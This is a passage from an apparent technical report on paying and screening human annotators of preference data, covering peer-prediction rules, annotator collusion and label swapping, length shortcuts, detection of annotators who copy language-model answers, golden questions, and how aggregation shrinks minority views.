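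Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, raise two objections to the experiment. Participants only had to report a signal they had been given, which took almost no effort, so those paid a flat fee had little to gain from being lazy. The researchers also didn't tell participants that honesty was an equilibrium, whereas a real developer would. Both objections are fair. The experiment also used a rule under which dishonesty paid more, so it provides little evidence about rules that pay nothing for constant answers. But it shows that strangers can learn to coordinate just by watching their earnings, and annotators who label for months with itemized pay would have far more chances to learn.

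Later experiments haven't settled the matter. Lehmann notes that every group in a 2020 trial of peer prediction for long-term forecasts did worse than a random guesser. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe the evidence as limited and mixed, and say the results depend on details such as whether uninformative equilibria exist.

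Jurca and Faltings remove the constant equilibria by comparing each report with at least three others. Even good responses get an occasional rejection, so unanimity is a little suspicious, and their rule pays an annotator when all but one of the others agree with them. With four annotators and the numbers above, their formulas give $12.36 for a rejection if exactly two of the other three also reject, and $6.29 for an acceptance if exactly two of the others also accept. A tiny payment for contradicting a unanimous group makes sure that someone always wants to break ranks. Honest annotators earn about $1.82 on average, compared with $1.15 under the cheapest four-annotator rule that ignores collusion. (Both rules make honesty worth at least $1 more than lying.)

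Dasgupta and Ghosh's bonus-penalty rule achieves the same thing more simply, because the penalty for agreeing on unrelated tasks cancels the bonus. Bayesian truth serum (BTS) offers weaker protection. If everyone answers A and predicts 100% for A, all scores are zero. But when the information score and the prediction score have equal weight, honest annotators also earn zero on average, since payments to the whole group always sum to zero. Honest annotators earn more than these colluders only if the prediction score has less weight, and the difference can be very small. For example, if 30 of 100 honest annotators vote for B and everyone predicts 20% for B, they earn an average of 0.014 when the weight of the prediction score is halved.

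### Everyone swaps the labels

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays annotators as much when they all swap the two labels as when they all report honestly. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that a developer who doesn't know the annotators' common prior can't always pay less for swapping than for honesty.

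The proof compares two worlds. In world 1, honest annotators would accept 70% of responses. World 2 is its mirror image, where they would accept 30%. If everyone in world 2 swaps the labels, the developer receives exactly the same mix of reports, with the same pattern of agreement, as from honest annotators in world 1. Payments depend only on the reports, so they must be the same too. With H for the average pay of honest annotators and S for the pay of annotators who swap,

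S₂ = H₁ and S₁ = H₂.

Suppose honesty always paid strictly more than swapping. Then H₁ > S₁ = H₂ in world 1, and H₂ > S₂ = H₁ in world 2. These inequalities contradict each other, so swapping must pay at least as much as honesty in at least one world. Asking annotators for predictions as well doesn't help, because they can swap those too.

A developer who does know the prior can sometimes do better. Kong and colleagues show that with two labels, a suitable scoring rule and a small change to peer prediction can make honesty pay strictly more than every other equilibrium, including those in which annotators randomize. But this requires one label to be more common than the other. In preference comparisons with a shuffled order, left and right win equally often, so the prior stays the same when the labels are swapped, and annotators who all swap them earn exactly as much as honest ones. The developer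 could record answers as "longer" and "shorter" instead, since annotators probably prefer one of these more often.

Without a known prior, the best remaining goal is to pay more for honesty than for any other strategy except swapping labels. Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism comes close by paying each annotator for agreement and the group for disagreement between annotators with different opinions. Annotators who know one another's strategies will use that knowledge to agree more, which raises their individual scores but lowers the group's payment. Honesty therefore pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all annotators use the same strategy, except swapping labels, which pays the same. If annotators use different strategies, the guarantee is only approximate and requires many annotators.

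Swapping is probably the least likely of the four threats, because it takes as much work as answering honestly, may earn nothing extra and requires nearly everyone to take part. It would be the most damaging, since the reward model would learn to score worse responses higher, but even a few trusted answers could reveal it.

### Part of the pool colludes

A more realistic clique includes only some of the annotators. Jurca and Faltings distinguish cases by how many annotators collude, whether they can play different roles and whether they can pay each other. Their results assume that the developer knows the prior.

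| Who colludes | Members can't pay each other | Members can pay each other |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all with the same strategy | Honesty can be the only equilibrium of this kind | Jurca and Faltings leave this case out, because members who can pay each other could also play different roles |
| Everyone, with roles agreed before reading | Dishonest equilibria always exist, but each can leave some member worse off than honesty would | No rule works |
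| Everyone, after comparing judgments | No rule gives a strict reason to be honest | No rule works |
| Part of the pool | Honesty can be each member's best choice for cliques of up to half the pool | A rule exists even if only one annotator is honest, but it may be very expensive |

If annotators compare judgments before reporting, the developer cannot use payments to motivate honest reports. Suppose Ana knows that two of the other three annotators will accept a response. Her pay depends only on that number and her own report, so whether she found the response acceptable has no effect on which label pays her more.

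If annotators can only agree on roles in advance, the developer has some leverage but can't rule out every dishonest equilibrium. For honesty to work, accepting must pay more than rejecting when some particular number of other annotators accept. Suppose just enough annotators always accept that each of them has that number of others accepting, and the rest always reject. The accepting annotators have no reason to change. If a rejecting annotator would gain by accepting, they switch, and this repeats until no one else would gain or everyone accepts. Either outcome is an equilibrium. The developer can still set the payments so that some members of the split earn almost nothing, and they will probably refuse to join if the others can't compensate them.

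When some annotators are sure to be honest, payments can protect much better against collusion. If a clique makes up no more than half the pool, a payment rule can make honesty the best choice for each member, whatever the other members report. No rule can guarantee this for a larger clique, because its members can submit reports that offset the honest ones. Jurca and Faltings give payments for four annotators that withstand a clique of two. Under these payments, honest annotators earn about $1.25 on average, only 9% more than under the cheapest rule.

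In 5,000 randomly generated problems with pools of 5 to 25 annotators, protecting against colluding groups of less than a third of the pool added almost nothing to the cost of payments. The cost rose exponentially for larger groups. In more than 95% of the problems, some payment rule withstood collusion by half the pool.

Protection against one kind of collusion can make another kind worse. Jurca and Faltings also consider a version of their near-unanimity rule that pays a tiny amount for unanimous reports. They say that if one of the four annotators is honest, honesty is the only equilibrium for the other three. But their own payments create another equilibrium, in which the three always reject. The rule rewards groups with a single dissenter, so each of the three earns $12.36 whenever the honest annotator accepts, which happens 75% of the time. That averages $9.27, about five times what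 honesty pays, and any of the three who accepted instead would earn nothing.

Cliques whose members can pay each other are harder to deter, because they can compensate anyone who loses money. The most common case is one person with several accounts, who cares only about their total payment. Jurca and Faltings show that honesty can maximize this total if at least one other annotator is honest. Their rule treats the accounts as a single forecaster. The number of accounts that accept a response implies a probability that the honest annotator will accept it, and the total payment is a proper score for that forecast.

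Several limitations make this result less useful in practice. The cost grows exponentially once the accounts make up more than half of the pool, and a rule designed for a clique of one size is not guaranteed to deter a smaller one. The theorem also assumes that each account provides an independent judgment, but a person with ten accounts would normally read the response once and form a single judgment.

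### How large a clique must be to profit

Jurca and Faltings design new payments for each case. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead calculate how large a clique an existing rule can withstand. They study the peer prediction rule of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, but score each annotator against all the others and pay the average. Members of the clique can agree on a plan before they read a response, but they can't share their opinions of it afterwards.

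Their example has 100 annotators, each of whom accepts two thirds of responses. An annotator who finds a response acceptable expects 80% of the others to agree, and one who finds it unacceptable expects 60% to agree. The payments below use a version of the Brier score in which higher is better.

| Ana's report | Peer accepts | Peer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Unacceptable | 0.28 | 0.68 |

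If everyone is honest, Ana earns 0.68 on average when she accepts and 0.52 when she rejects, so her overall average is

⅔ × 0.68 + ⅓ × 0.52 ≈ 0.627.

Now suppose that a clique of k annotators accepts everything. Each member earns 0.92 against every other member and, on average, 0.52 against an honest annotator. The average over all 99 peers is

(0.92 × (k − 1) + 0.52 × (100 − k)) / 99.

This is 0.625 for k = 27, slightly less than the payment for honesty, and 0.629 for k = 28, slightly more. The clique therefore starts to profit at 28 members, where the gain is only 0.4%. With 50 members, the gain is about 15%.

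Han and colleagues' theorem gives the same threshold. The largest clique that cannot profit by accepting everything has

⌊(n − 1) × L / G⌋ + 1

members, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. L is what an annotator loses, against an honest peer, by accepting a response they found unacceptable, here 0.52 − 0.20 = 0.32. G is the difference that the peer's report makes to someone who accepts, here 0.92 + 0.28 = 1.2. This gives ⌊26.4⌋ + 1 = 27. The paper's own commentary says that 27 members are enough to succeed, but by its theorem 27 is the largest number that fails.

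Accepting everything is the clique's best plan in this example. Rejecting everything would take 81 members, and the proof shows that a more elaborate plan, even one that gives members different roles, cannot raise their average pay above the honest level in a clique of 27 or fewer. If members join only when they never expect to lose, even after finding a response unacceptable, the clique needs 45 members.

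The threshold is roughly a fixed share of the pool, about 27% here. In a pool of ten annotators, four would be enough. A clique that can choose its own tasks could therefore reach the threshold on the pairs it cares about with far fewer members than under random assignment. The scoring rule makes little difference in this example, since the logarithmic score raises the largest safe clique only from 27 to 28.

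### Manipulating predictions under BTS

Under BTS, a clique can manipulate both the answers and the predictions. The following figures come from applying the BTS formulas to a case invented for this report.

Suppose again that 30 of 100 annotators choose B and everybody predicts 20% for it. One annotator now predicts 1% instead. This lowers the geometric mean of the predictions, which raises the information score of everyone who chose B by

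ln(0.20/0.01) / 100 ≈ 0.03.

The annotator's own prediction score falls by

0.30 × ln(0.20/0.01) + 0.70 × ln(0.80/0.99) ≈ 0.75.

The scheme therefore needs about 25 partners who answer B for their combined gains to cover the loss. If all 30 annotators who chose B belong to the clique and all of them predict 1%, each gains about 0.15 on balance, at the expense of the 70 who chose A. But each member could gain another 0.72 by secretly predicting 20% again, so the agreement won't last unless members can check on each other or one person controls the accounts. A smaller lie needs fewer partners. Predicting 15% instead of 20% loses a member 0.044, which the combined gains of about 15 partners would cover.

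Coordinating answers is much easier. Suppose 30% of honest annotators choose B and everyone correctly predicts this. If ten of the 100 agree to choose B whatever they think, its share rises to 37%, which makes it surprisingly common. Each member of the clique then earns ln(0.37/0.30) = 0.21, minus about 0.01 for a slightly inaccurate prediction. The honest annotators could prevent this only by anticipating the clique in their predictions. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium under BTS doesn't cover such cases because it applies only to one annotator deviating at a time.

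### Everyone uses the same shortcut

Annotators can also coordinate without agreeing to if they all notice the same easy cue. In preference comparisons, the obvious cue is length. We can calculate from Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula what their bonus-penalty rule would pay if everyone picked the longer response, though they don't report this result themselves.

In one batch of four pairs, the longer response is on the left twice and on the right twice. Ana and Ben always agree on a shared pair, so the bonus is 1. For two different pairs, the chance that the longer response is on the same side is one third, so the average payment is 1 − ⅓, or about 0.67. In a large batch, the chance is one half and the payment is 0.50. The table compares this with honest annotators who make mistakes independently, assuming that the better response is also on each side equally often.

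| What all annotators do | Batch of four pairs | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly and are right 80% of the time | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Judge honestly and are right 90% of the time | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Pick the longer response | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Annotators who look only at length would earn as much as perfect judges and more than imperfect ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem doesn't rule this out, because in their model an annotator either makes an effort and forms a judgment or makes none and learns nothing about the task. Length gives annotators information for almost no effort, and it is perfectly correlated between them. The penalty doesn't cancel this correlation, because which response is longer changes from pair to pair.

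*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) drew attention to the problem that annotators may do better by coordinating on an unintended signal than by reporting honestly. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder et al., 2016), which introduced the correlated agreement mechanism, acknowledges this possibility. Payments based on mutual information have the same weakness, since they reward any pattern in one annotator's labels that helps to predict another's.

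Honesty may not be an equilibrium when annotators are paid for agreeing with each other. Suppose Ben is honest and right 80% of the time, and so is Ana when she reads carefully. They agree on 68% of pairs. If the longer response is the better one in 85% of pairs, Ana would agree with Ben 71% of the time by always picking the longer one, so she earns more by not reading.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example in which careful reading adds little to an annotator's pay. Annotators can judge an essay by its length, its writing style or its quality. Length is obvious to everyone, style takes some effort, and quality takes more than twice as much effort as style. If the developer pays for mutual information with another annotator's signals, an annotator earns 0.693 by checking length alone and 0.919 by also checking style. Adding quality raises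 this only to 0.931, an increase of about 1%, and few people would do more than twice the work for that.

The proposed solution is to pay separately for the information each judgment adds beyond those that take less effort. Annotators report their opinion of an essay's quality and can also report what they would have said after a quick look. The developer then compares opinions about quality only between essays that are similar in length and style. This assumes that careful annotators know what careless ones would answer, which is plausible for length. But very little information remains after removing what length and style reveal, so the developer has to pay a high rate for it. In the example, the developer pays about 760 times as much per unit of information about quality as for information about style, which would also magnify any chance error in measuring it.

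The same idea works in the length example. If the developer calculates the penalty only from pairs where the longer response is on the same side, annotators who always pick the longer one get a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 1, so they earn nothing. Honest annotators who are right 80% of the time still earn 0.18 if length is unrelated to which response is better. But the developer has to know which cue annotators are using.

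### Copying a language model's answers

Annotators can now use language models as a shared cue for almost any task. They can paste both responses into a chatbot and report its choice. Annotators who do this will often get the same answer, so they agree with one another without reading the responses. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that up to 40% of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers given a summarization task used language models for it.

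*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correlated agreement mechanism to annotators who copy a language model's labels. The developer first has a language model label the same comparisons. Ana's score is her agreement with another annotator, Ben, on a shared comparison, minus the agreement between her label on one comparison and his label on a different one that the developer's model labeled the same way. If the developer's labels match the copied ones, copying raises both agreement terms equally and earns about zero. Judgments that the model doesn't predict still earn a positive score.

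How well this works depends on how closely the developer's labels match the copied ones. To deter every kind of cheating, the developer's labels would have to account for nearly all of the correlation between copied labels, and between copied labels and the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models and found that this requirement generally isn't met. Even two runs of the same model remained correlated after the researchers accounted for a third.

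A weaker condition is enough to deter simple cheats, who copy or guess on some comparisons and label the rest honestly. After conditioning on the developer's labels, two honest annotators' labels only have to be more closely correlated than those of two copiers, or of a copier and an honest annotator. This generally held when the developer used the same model as the cheats. In the preference data, before conditioning, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to a human expert's than two experts' labels were to each other. After conditioning on a separate set of GPT-4 labels, the two experts' labels were more closely related.

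The researchers then tested how well the scores detected cheats. They replaced some of the annotators in the MultiPref preference data with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the majority's answer on 90% of comparisons and guessed on the rest. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

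| Method | Average | Lowest tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | Up to 0.40 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | Up to 0.41 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | Up to 0.43 |
| Agreement only where it differs from the model | 0.70 | Up to 0.45 |
| Correlated agreement, conditioned on the model | 0.85 | Up to 0.77 |

In their worst trials, the four other methods rated cheats above the original annotators more than half the time. The conditioned method was also the most accurate on average in three tests on hateful, offensive and toxic comments, but it beat ordinary correlated agreement by only 1 to 2 points. Dawid-Skene often did better than the conditioned method when all the cheats guessed or followed the majority and none copied a model. With 15% of annotators copying, model labels for half of the comparisons were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the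 combinations tested, so the developer doesn't need to have the model label everything.

The researchers simulated the cheating in these experiments and treated all original labels as honest, although some of those annotators may have cheated too. Nobody's pay depended on the scores, so the results show how well the method detects copying but not whether it would deter annotators from copying. An annotator who knew the rule could switch to a less common chatbot, whose answers the developer's labels would predict less well. The weaker guarantee would also not cover an annotator who read the responses and combined their own judgment with the chatbot's.

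The method can also penalize honest annotators. If Ana's sincere preferences are very close to GPT-4's, her labels add little to what the developer's model already predicts, so she scores like someone who copied GPT-4's labels.

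## What a small number of trusted answers adds

A clique can mislead a latent-annotator model because the labels alone don't show which group of annotators to believe. Payment rules that only compare annotators with each other have the same weakness, because they can't always distinguish honest labels from swapped ones. Trusted answers, which the developer knows independently of the annotators, provide evidence of which labels are right. In the example of three colluders against four honest annotators, the clique's random labels would match all ten trusted answers only about once in a thousand times. If pay depends on matching trusted answers, annotators who swap their labels lose money however many others do the same.

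Using the trusted answers to test annotators directly, singly or in groups, is safer than adding them to the batch as known labels. In that example, adding ten known labels to a batch of 100 pairs would not correct the Dawid-Skene model. The wrong solution, now with an accuracy of 95% for the clique, would still fit better because it explains the clique's agreement on the other 90 pairs.

### Choosing which group to believe

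Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study what a developer can achieve when most annotators may be hostile. Annotators rate items, such as responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fraction α of them are reliable, which here means that their ratings match the developer's on average and their errors are independent. The rest may give any ratings, collude, and know exactly how the reliable annotators behave. The developer rates a few items personally and wants to find the best fraction β of all the items.

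The developer needs these personal ratings if α is below one half, because the adversaries could then form a second group that looks just like the reliable one, except that its members rate as if the list of items had been shuffled. They would agree with each other just as well as the reliable annotators do. But the pool has room for at most 1/α groups as large as the reliable one, so with α = 0.2 the developer has to choose between at most five. Choosing takes only a few ratings, however large the pool is.

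The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each annotator a random selection of items to rate.
2. Estimate which items each annotator would put at the top, including items they never saw. Two annotators rarely share items, so the algorithm fits the whole table at once and favors tables built from a few common patterns. Reliable annotators end up with nearly the same list.
3. Have the developer rate some random items after the annotators have finished, so that adversaries can't adapt to these ratings.
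4. Keep the fraction α of annotators whose lists do best on the developer's ratings.
5. Average these lists and draw the final selection from the average.

The algorithm limits the length of every list. Otherwise a spammer who gave top ratings to half of the items would have more influence than an honest annotator who gave them to 10%.

With a probability of 99%, the selected items are on average at most ε worse than the best ones, provided that the numbers of ratings reach these levels, up to constant factors:

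ratings per annotator: 1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

ratings by the developer: ln(1/(αβε)) / (β ε²)

This assumes there are as many items as annotators. With ten times as many items, each annotator does ten times as much work, but the developer's work stays the same. If the reliable fraction falls from 50% to 25%, the annotators' work increases eightfold and the developer's increases only slightly.

The number of ratings required from each annotator can be impractically large. With α and β at 0.5 and ε at 0.2, and ignoring the constants, the formulas require 150 ratings from the developer and 10,000 from each annotator. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the developer's number is close to the minimum, but they think the annotators' number could probably be much lower. The formula they hope for would require about 35 ratings from each annotator.

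Reliable annotators can be harsher or more lenient than the developer, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order. A minority of annotators can therefore prevail over a hostile majority, but only if the developer roughly shares their ranking. The algorithm discards an honest group with a different ranking just as it discards a clique.

### Removing annotators who fail a test

Later work uses trusted answers to shrink the pool step by step. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) train a classifier on labels from a crowd that may be mostly adversarial, with occasional help from an expert who is always right. They build on a 2017 framework by Charikar and colleagues.

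Suppose 20% of annotators are honest and each errs at most 1% of the time on any item. Adversaries and mistaken honest annotators make up about 80.2% of the pool. If more than that share agrees on a label, the label must be right. If the majority is smaller, at least 19.8% of the annotators are wrong, whichever side is right. The developer asks the expert about such an item and removes everyone who got it wrong. Adversaries can therefore either vote with the honest annotators, which yields a correct label, or disagree and risk removal. In this example, five expert answers would be enough to leave honest annotators in the majority.

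Zeng and Shen prove that neither the number of expert answers nor the average number of labels per item has to grow with the dataset. They also show that comparisons, in which annotators say which of two items is more likely to belong to a category, can replace most of the ordinary labels. But their proof requires honest annotators to make errors less than α/16 of the time, where α is the fraction of annotators who are honest. If 20% are honest, the limit is 1.25%. That may be realistic for simple facts, but it isn't for preference data like MultiPref, where careful annotators often disagree.

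### Spot checks or peer prediction

A developer who has trusted answers can also pay annotators for matching them. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* examines whether peer prediction is still useful then. In its model, the developer checks each report with probability p and pays according to the result. For unchecked reports, annotators receive either a fixed sum or a peer prediction payment. They can read carefully or rely on a cue that everyone sees without effort, such as length.

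With a fixed sum for unchecked reports, careful work pays if

p × (extra pay for careful work when checked) > cost of the effort.

When a developer checks reports against trusted answers, an annotator's pay doesn't have to depend on what other annotators do. For example, suppose a checked annotator earns $1 for matching the trusted answer but loses $1 if their label on another comparison matches the trusted answer to an unrelated one. An annotator who is right 80% of the time earns an average of $0.30 per check, while one who picks the longer response earns nothing on average if length is unrelated to quality. If an annotator values the effort of careful reading at 5 cents per comparison, the developer has to check at least one report in six for the average payment to cover it.

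Now suppose the developer pays for unchecked reports by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule at the same rate. As in the earlier example of this rule, honest annotators earn 18 cents per unchecked report, and annotators who all pick the longer response earn 50 cents. To make honest reporting pay more than all picking the longer response, the developer has to check about 60% of reports.

The researchers prove more generally that if the shortcut would pay more than honesty when effort is free and there are no checks, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. Under mild conditions, this result covers every peer prediction rule they knew of that works without prior knowledge of annotators' beliefs. Annotators can be persuaded one at a time with spot checks, but under peer prediction a whole group has to give up a profitable arrangement.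 The 2016 paper's subtitle was "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*, the journal version by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), reaches the same conclusion.

The result requires honesty to pay at least as much as any other equilibrium, which is a demanding standard. If honesty only has to be an equilibrium, the developer in the example needs no checks, because an annotator with honest colleagues earns 18 cents for reading carefully and nothing for following the cue. Peer prediction therefore makes things worse only if annotators are likely to coordinate on a shortcut.

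The model also assumes that annotators don't mind risk and that payments cost the developer nothing, which suits grades or points better than wages. At $10 per point, the developer could check only one report in sixty, but annotators would then gain or lose $10 on a single comparison. The model treats effort as all or nothing, but real annotators can read a little less carefully, and rare checks reveal little about such small differences.

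Peer prediction can also extend a few checks to many annotators if the developer arranges them in layers. De Alfaro and colleagues proposed this in 2015 for students who grade each other. Trusted graders check the top layer of students, and each lower layer is rewarded for agreeing with the layer above, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. If the top layer had ten annotators, and each annotator in the top two layers had ten more below them, the developer would check 10 people out of 1,110. But all annotators have to know their layer and trust that those above them are honest.

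### Measuring effort in preference labels

Trusted answers are less informative when careful people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* models an annotator who reads a fraction η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If an expert labels the same comparisons, the two agree with probability

(1 + cη) / 2,

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(e − ½), p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers response 1, and e is the same probability for the expert. If both are 0.7, c is only 0.16. A perfectly careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time.

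The researchers estimated that telling these two apart would require checking 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator on three of four preference datasets, even with an ideal test. The fourth dataset, which had clearer preferences, needed far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert might have to check several hundred of them, and could almost as well label them all.

The proposed alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice and count how often they repeat their choice. Annotators who click at random do so 50% of the time. If careful annotators do so 95% of the time, c is 0.9. The number of checks needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to 1/c², so the developer needs about 1/32 as many as with the expert. If careful annotators repeat their choice only 75% of the time, as in the experiment that Xu and Jurgens report, the developer needs about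 a tenth as many as with the expert.

Self-consistency checks are fair to an honest minority, whose members can repeat their choices as well as anyone else. But an annotator who always picks the longer response also gets a perfect score, as does a saboteur who reverses every label. The model doesn't cover these cases because it assumes careless annotators choose at random. To catch these annotators, a developer still needs trusted answers from outside the annotator pool.

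### What makes a good golden question

Golden questions are test items with known answers, hidden among the ordinary comparisons. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* derives two criteria for them. The answers should be nearly certain, which brings c close to 1, and the questions should look like the other items, because annotators could otherwise recognize them and make an effort only on those.

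The researchers recommend using a few dozen to a hundred golden questions. Two or three are too few to separate careful annotators from less careful ones. In the coin-flipping model, an annotator who reads 95% of comparisons gets a golden question right 97.5% of the time, and one who reads 80% gets it right 90% of the time. With two questions and no errors allowed, they pass with probabilities of 95% and 81%. With thirty questions and one error allowed, the probabilities are 83% and 18%. Annotators can also attack a small set more easily, for instance by sharing the answers.

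The developer can find suitable items by running an existing reward model on the unlabeled comparisons, keeping those where it is most confident, and having experts review them. On most of the six datasets the researchers examined, a reward model matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

In their Prolific experiment, each annotator judged which response was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. Half of the annotators got golden questions that looked like the other comparisons. The other half got the same questions with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. The table shows annotators' accuracy on the seven ordinary comparisons.

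| Type of golden question | Passed both | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Tells annotators what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless annotators by 11 points instead of 7. With 45 people per version and seven comparisons each, that 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. All annotators could earn the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

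### Bonuses and proportional pay

The two papers also analyze how to turn test results into pay. Under a bonus contract, annotators receive an extra sum if their results pass a threshold. Under a linear contract, pay rises in proportion to the share of checks they pass. In the benchmark case, the developer can observe effort directly and pay a fixed wage for it. Real checks are noisy, so pay depends partly on luck, and annotators who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it.

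With n checks, the developer's loss compared with the benchmark shrinks as 1/√(n ln n) under the best bonus contract and as 1/n under the best linear one. Going from 100 to 400 checks reduces the loss to 44% of its former size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* also proves that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

Bonuses do worse because annotators respond to the test. If their effort were fixed above the threshold, the chance of wrongly failing them would fall exponentially with more checks. But when a test becomes more precise, annotators can lower their effort toward the threshold and still be fairly sure of passing, so some risk always remains. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* derives the same rate for a broad class of tests. It also points out that the threshold in a bonus contract gives the developer clearer control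 over how much effort annotators make. The rates don't show which contract is better with few checks, because the constants may differ.

### Ordinary users as annotators

Chatbot users sometimes see two responses to their own question and click on the one they prefer. They know best what they wanted, but they have little reason to read both responses, and a developer can't slip golden questions into conversations that users start themselves. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

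½ + η(μ − ½).

Clicks alone can't determine both a user's attentiveness and μ, the probability that an attentive user picks the stronger model. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or attentive only a fifth of the time with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. An EM algorithm then estimates how attentiveness varies across users, and the developer drops the least attentive ones. If μ is the same for everyone, the expert labels affect only the scale of the estimates, not the ranking of users who have made the same number of comparisons.

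They tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and a reward model made the attentive choices. In one test, a fifth of the users were mostly inattentive. Keeping the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 63% to 67% on prompts from UltraFeedback and from 67% to 73% on HelpSteer3. When both responses came from the same model, the clicks gave no information about attentiveness, so filtering did not help.

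The method can misclassify attentive users as inattentive because of their preferences. A user who reads everything but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers gets an η close to zero, so the developer discards their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by preference or topic, but each group would then need its own μ.

### Trusted answers about values

A golden question about whether a joke is offensive tests whether annotators agree with the person who wrote the answer key. In Coyne's terms, this test suits annotators whose role is to extend the designers' judgment, but not those whose role is to represent a population.

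The screening of applicants for InstructGPT was an early test of agreement with the designers. As Coyne describes it, the 75% threshold was a soft cutoff. The OpenAI researchers also compared applicants' rankings of responses with their own and graded answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. They later answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. These steps fit their aim of aligning the model to their own preferences. But they also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups. Coyne considers this inconsistent with that aim, because it treats annotators as having knowledge that the researchers lack.

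Such a cutoff can favor applicants who share the researchers' views over applicants who work carefully. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 30% of the test items concern taste or politics. A careful applicant who disagrees with the researchers on all of those items but agrees on the rest scores 70% and fails. An applicant who shares the researchers' views but clicks at random on 40% of items scores 80% and passes.

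Anthropic's researchers didn't filter annotators by agreement and banned only a few whose work was very poor. But they discussed hard cases with annotators on Slack, which Coyne thinks diluted the annotators' independent judgment. He is more concerned about developers who screen for agreement and then present the labels as the public's view. Such developers would seem to have handed responsibility for the model's behavior to the public while keeping most of the control.

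Developers can reduce this problem by using golden questions that people of all outlooks would answer alike, such as a choice between a relevant response and one that answers a different prompt. A reward model's high confidence in an answer doesn't guarantee such agreement, because the model may have learned mostly from one group. It is safer to test the questions on careful annotators from several groups and drop any that one group tends to fail. Such questions can catch random clicking, reversed labels and a habit of picking the longer response. They won't catch an annotator who labels honestly except on politics, and a political question that caught this annotator would also exclude people who sincerely hold the view the annotator's labels favor.

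## When aggregation and payment amplify the majority

Annotators with an unpopular opinion can lose influence even if the developer never tests anyone's views. Latent-annotator models infer the right label mainly from what most annotators report, so they treat consistent disagreement with the majority as error. The following example is a calculation from the Dawid-Skene formulas, not a published result.

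Suppose 100 annotators label every pair of responses. Seventy share one view of what makes a response good and 30 share another, and the two views favor different responses on 40% of pairs. All 100 are honest and equally careful, and each reports their own view correctly 90% of the time. The EM algorithm takes the majority's view as the right label on nearly every pair, so members of the majority get a reliability of 0.90. Members of the minority match that label 90% of the time where the views coincide and 10% of the time where they differ:

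0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

An annotator who clicked at random on four pairs out of five would get the same score. With the log-odds weights ln(p/(1 − p)), a majority vote counts for 2.20 and a minority vote for 0.32. The minority's share of the total weight is

(30 × 0.32) / (30 × 0.32 + 70 × 2.20) ≈ 0.06.

The minority makes up 30% of the pool but has about 6% of the influence. If the groups disagreed on half of the pairs, the minority's weight would be zero. If they disagreed on more than half, its weight would be negative, and the model would count the minority's labels in reverse.

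With 100 labels per pair, the majority would win almost every divided pair even in a plain vote. The weights matter more when each pair has only a few labels. If five annotators drawn at random label a divided pair, the minority's preferred response wins 22% of the time in a plain vote and about 6% of the time with the weights above.

Pooled Bradley-Terry training does not weight labels by annotator reliability, so the minority keeps its 30% weight. On a divided pair, 66% of the labels favor the majority's response, and a reward model flexible enough to match this rate learns a 66% preference for that response. Weighting each label by its annotator's log-odds raises this preference to 85%. Training only on the label inferred by the Dawid-Skene model raises it to nearly 100%.

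### What pooling rewards

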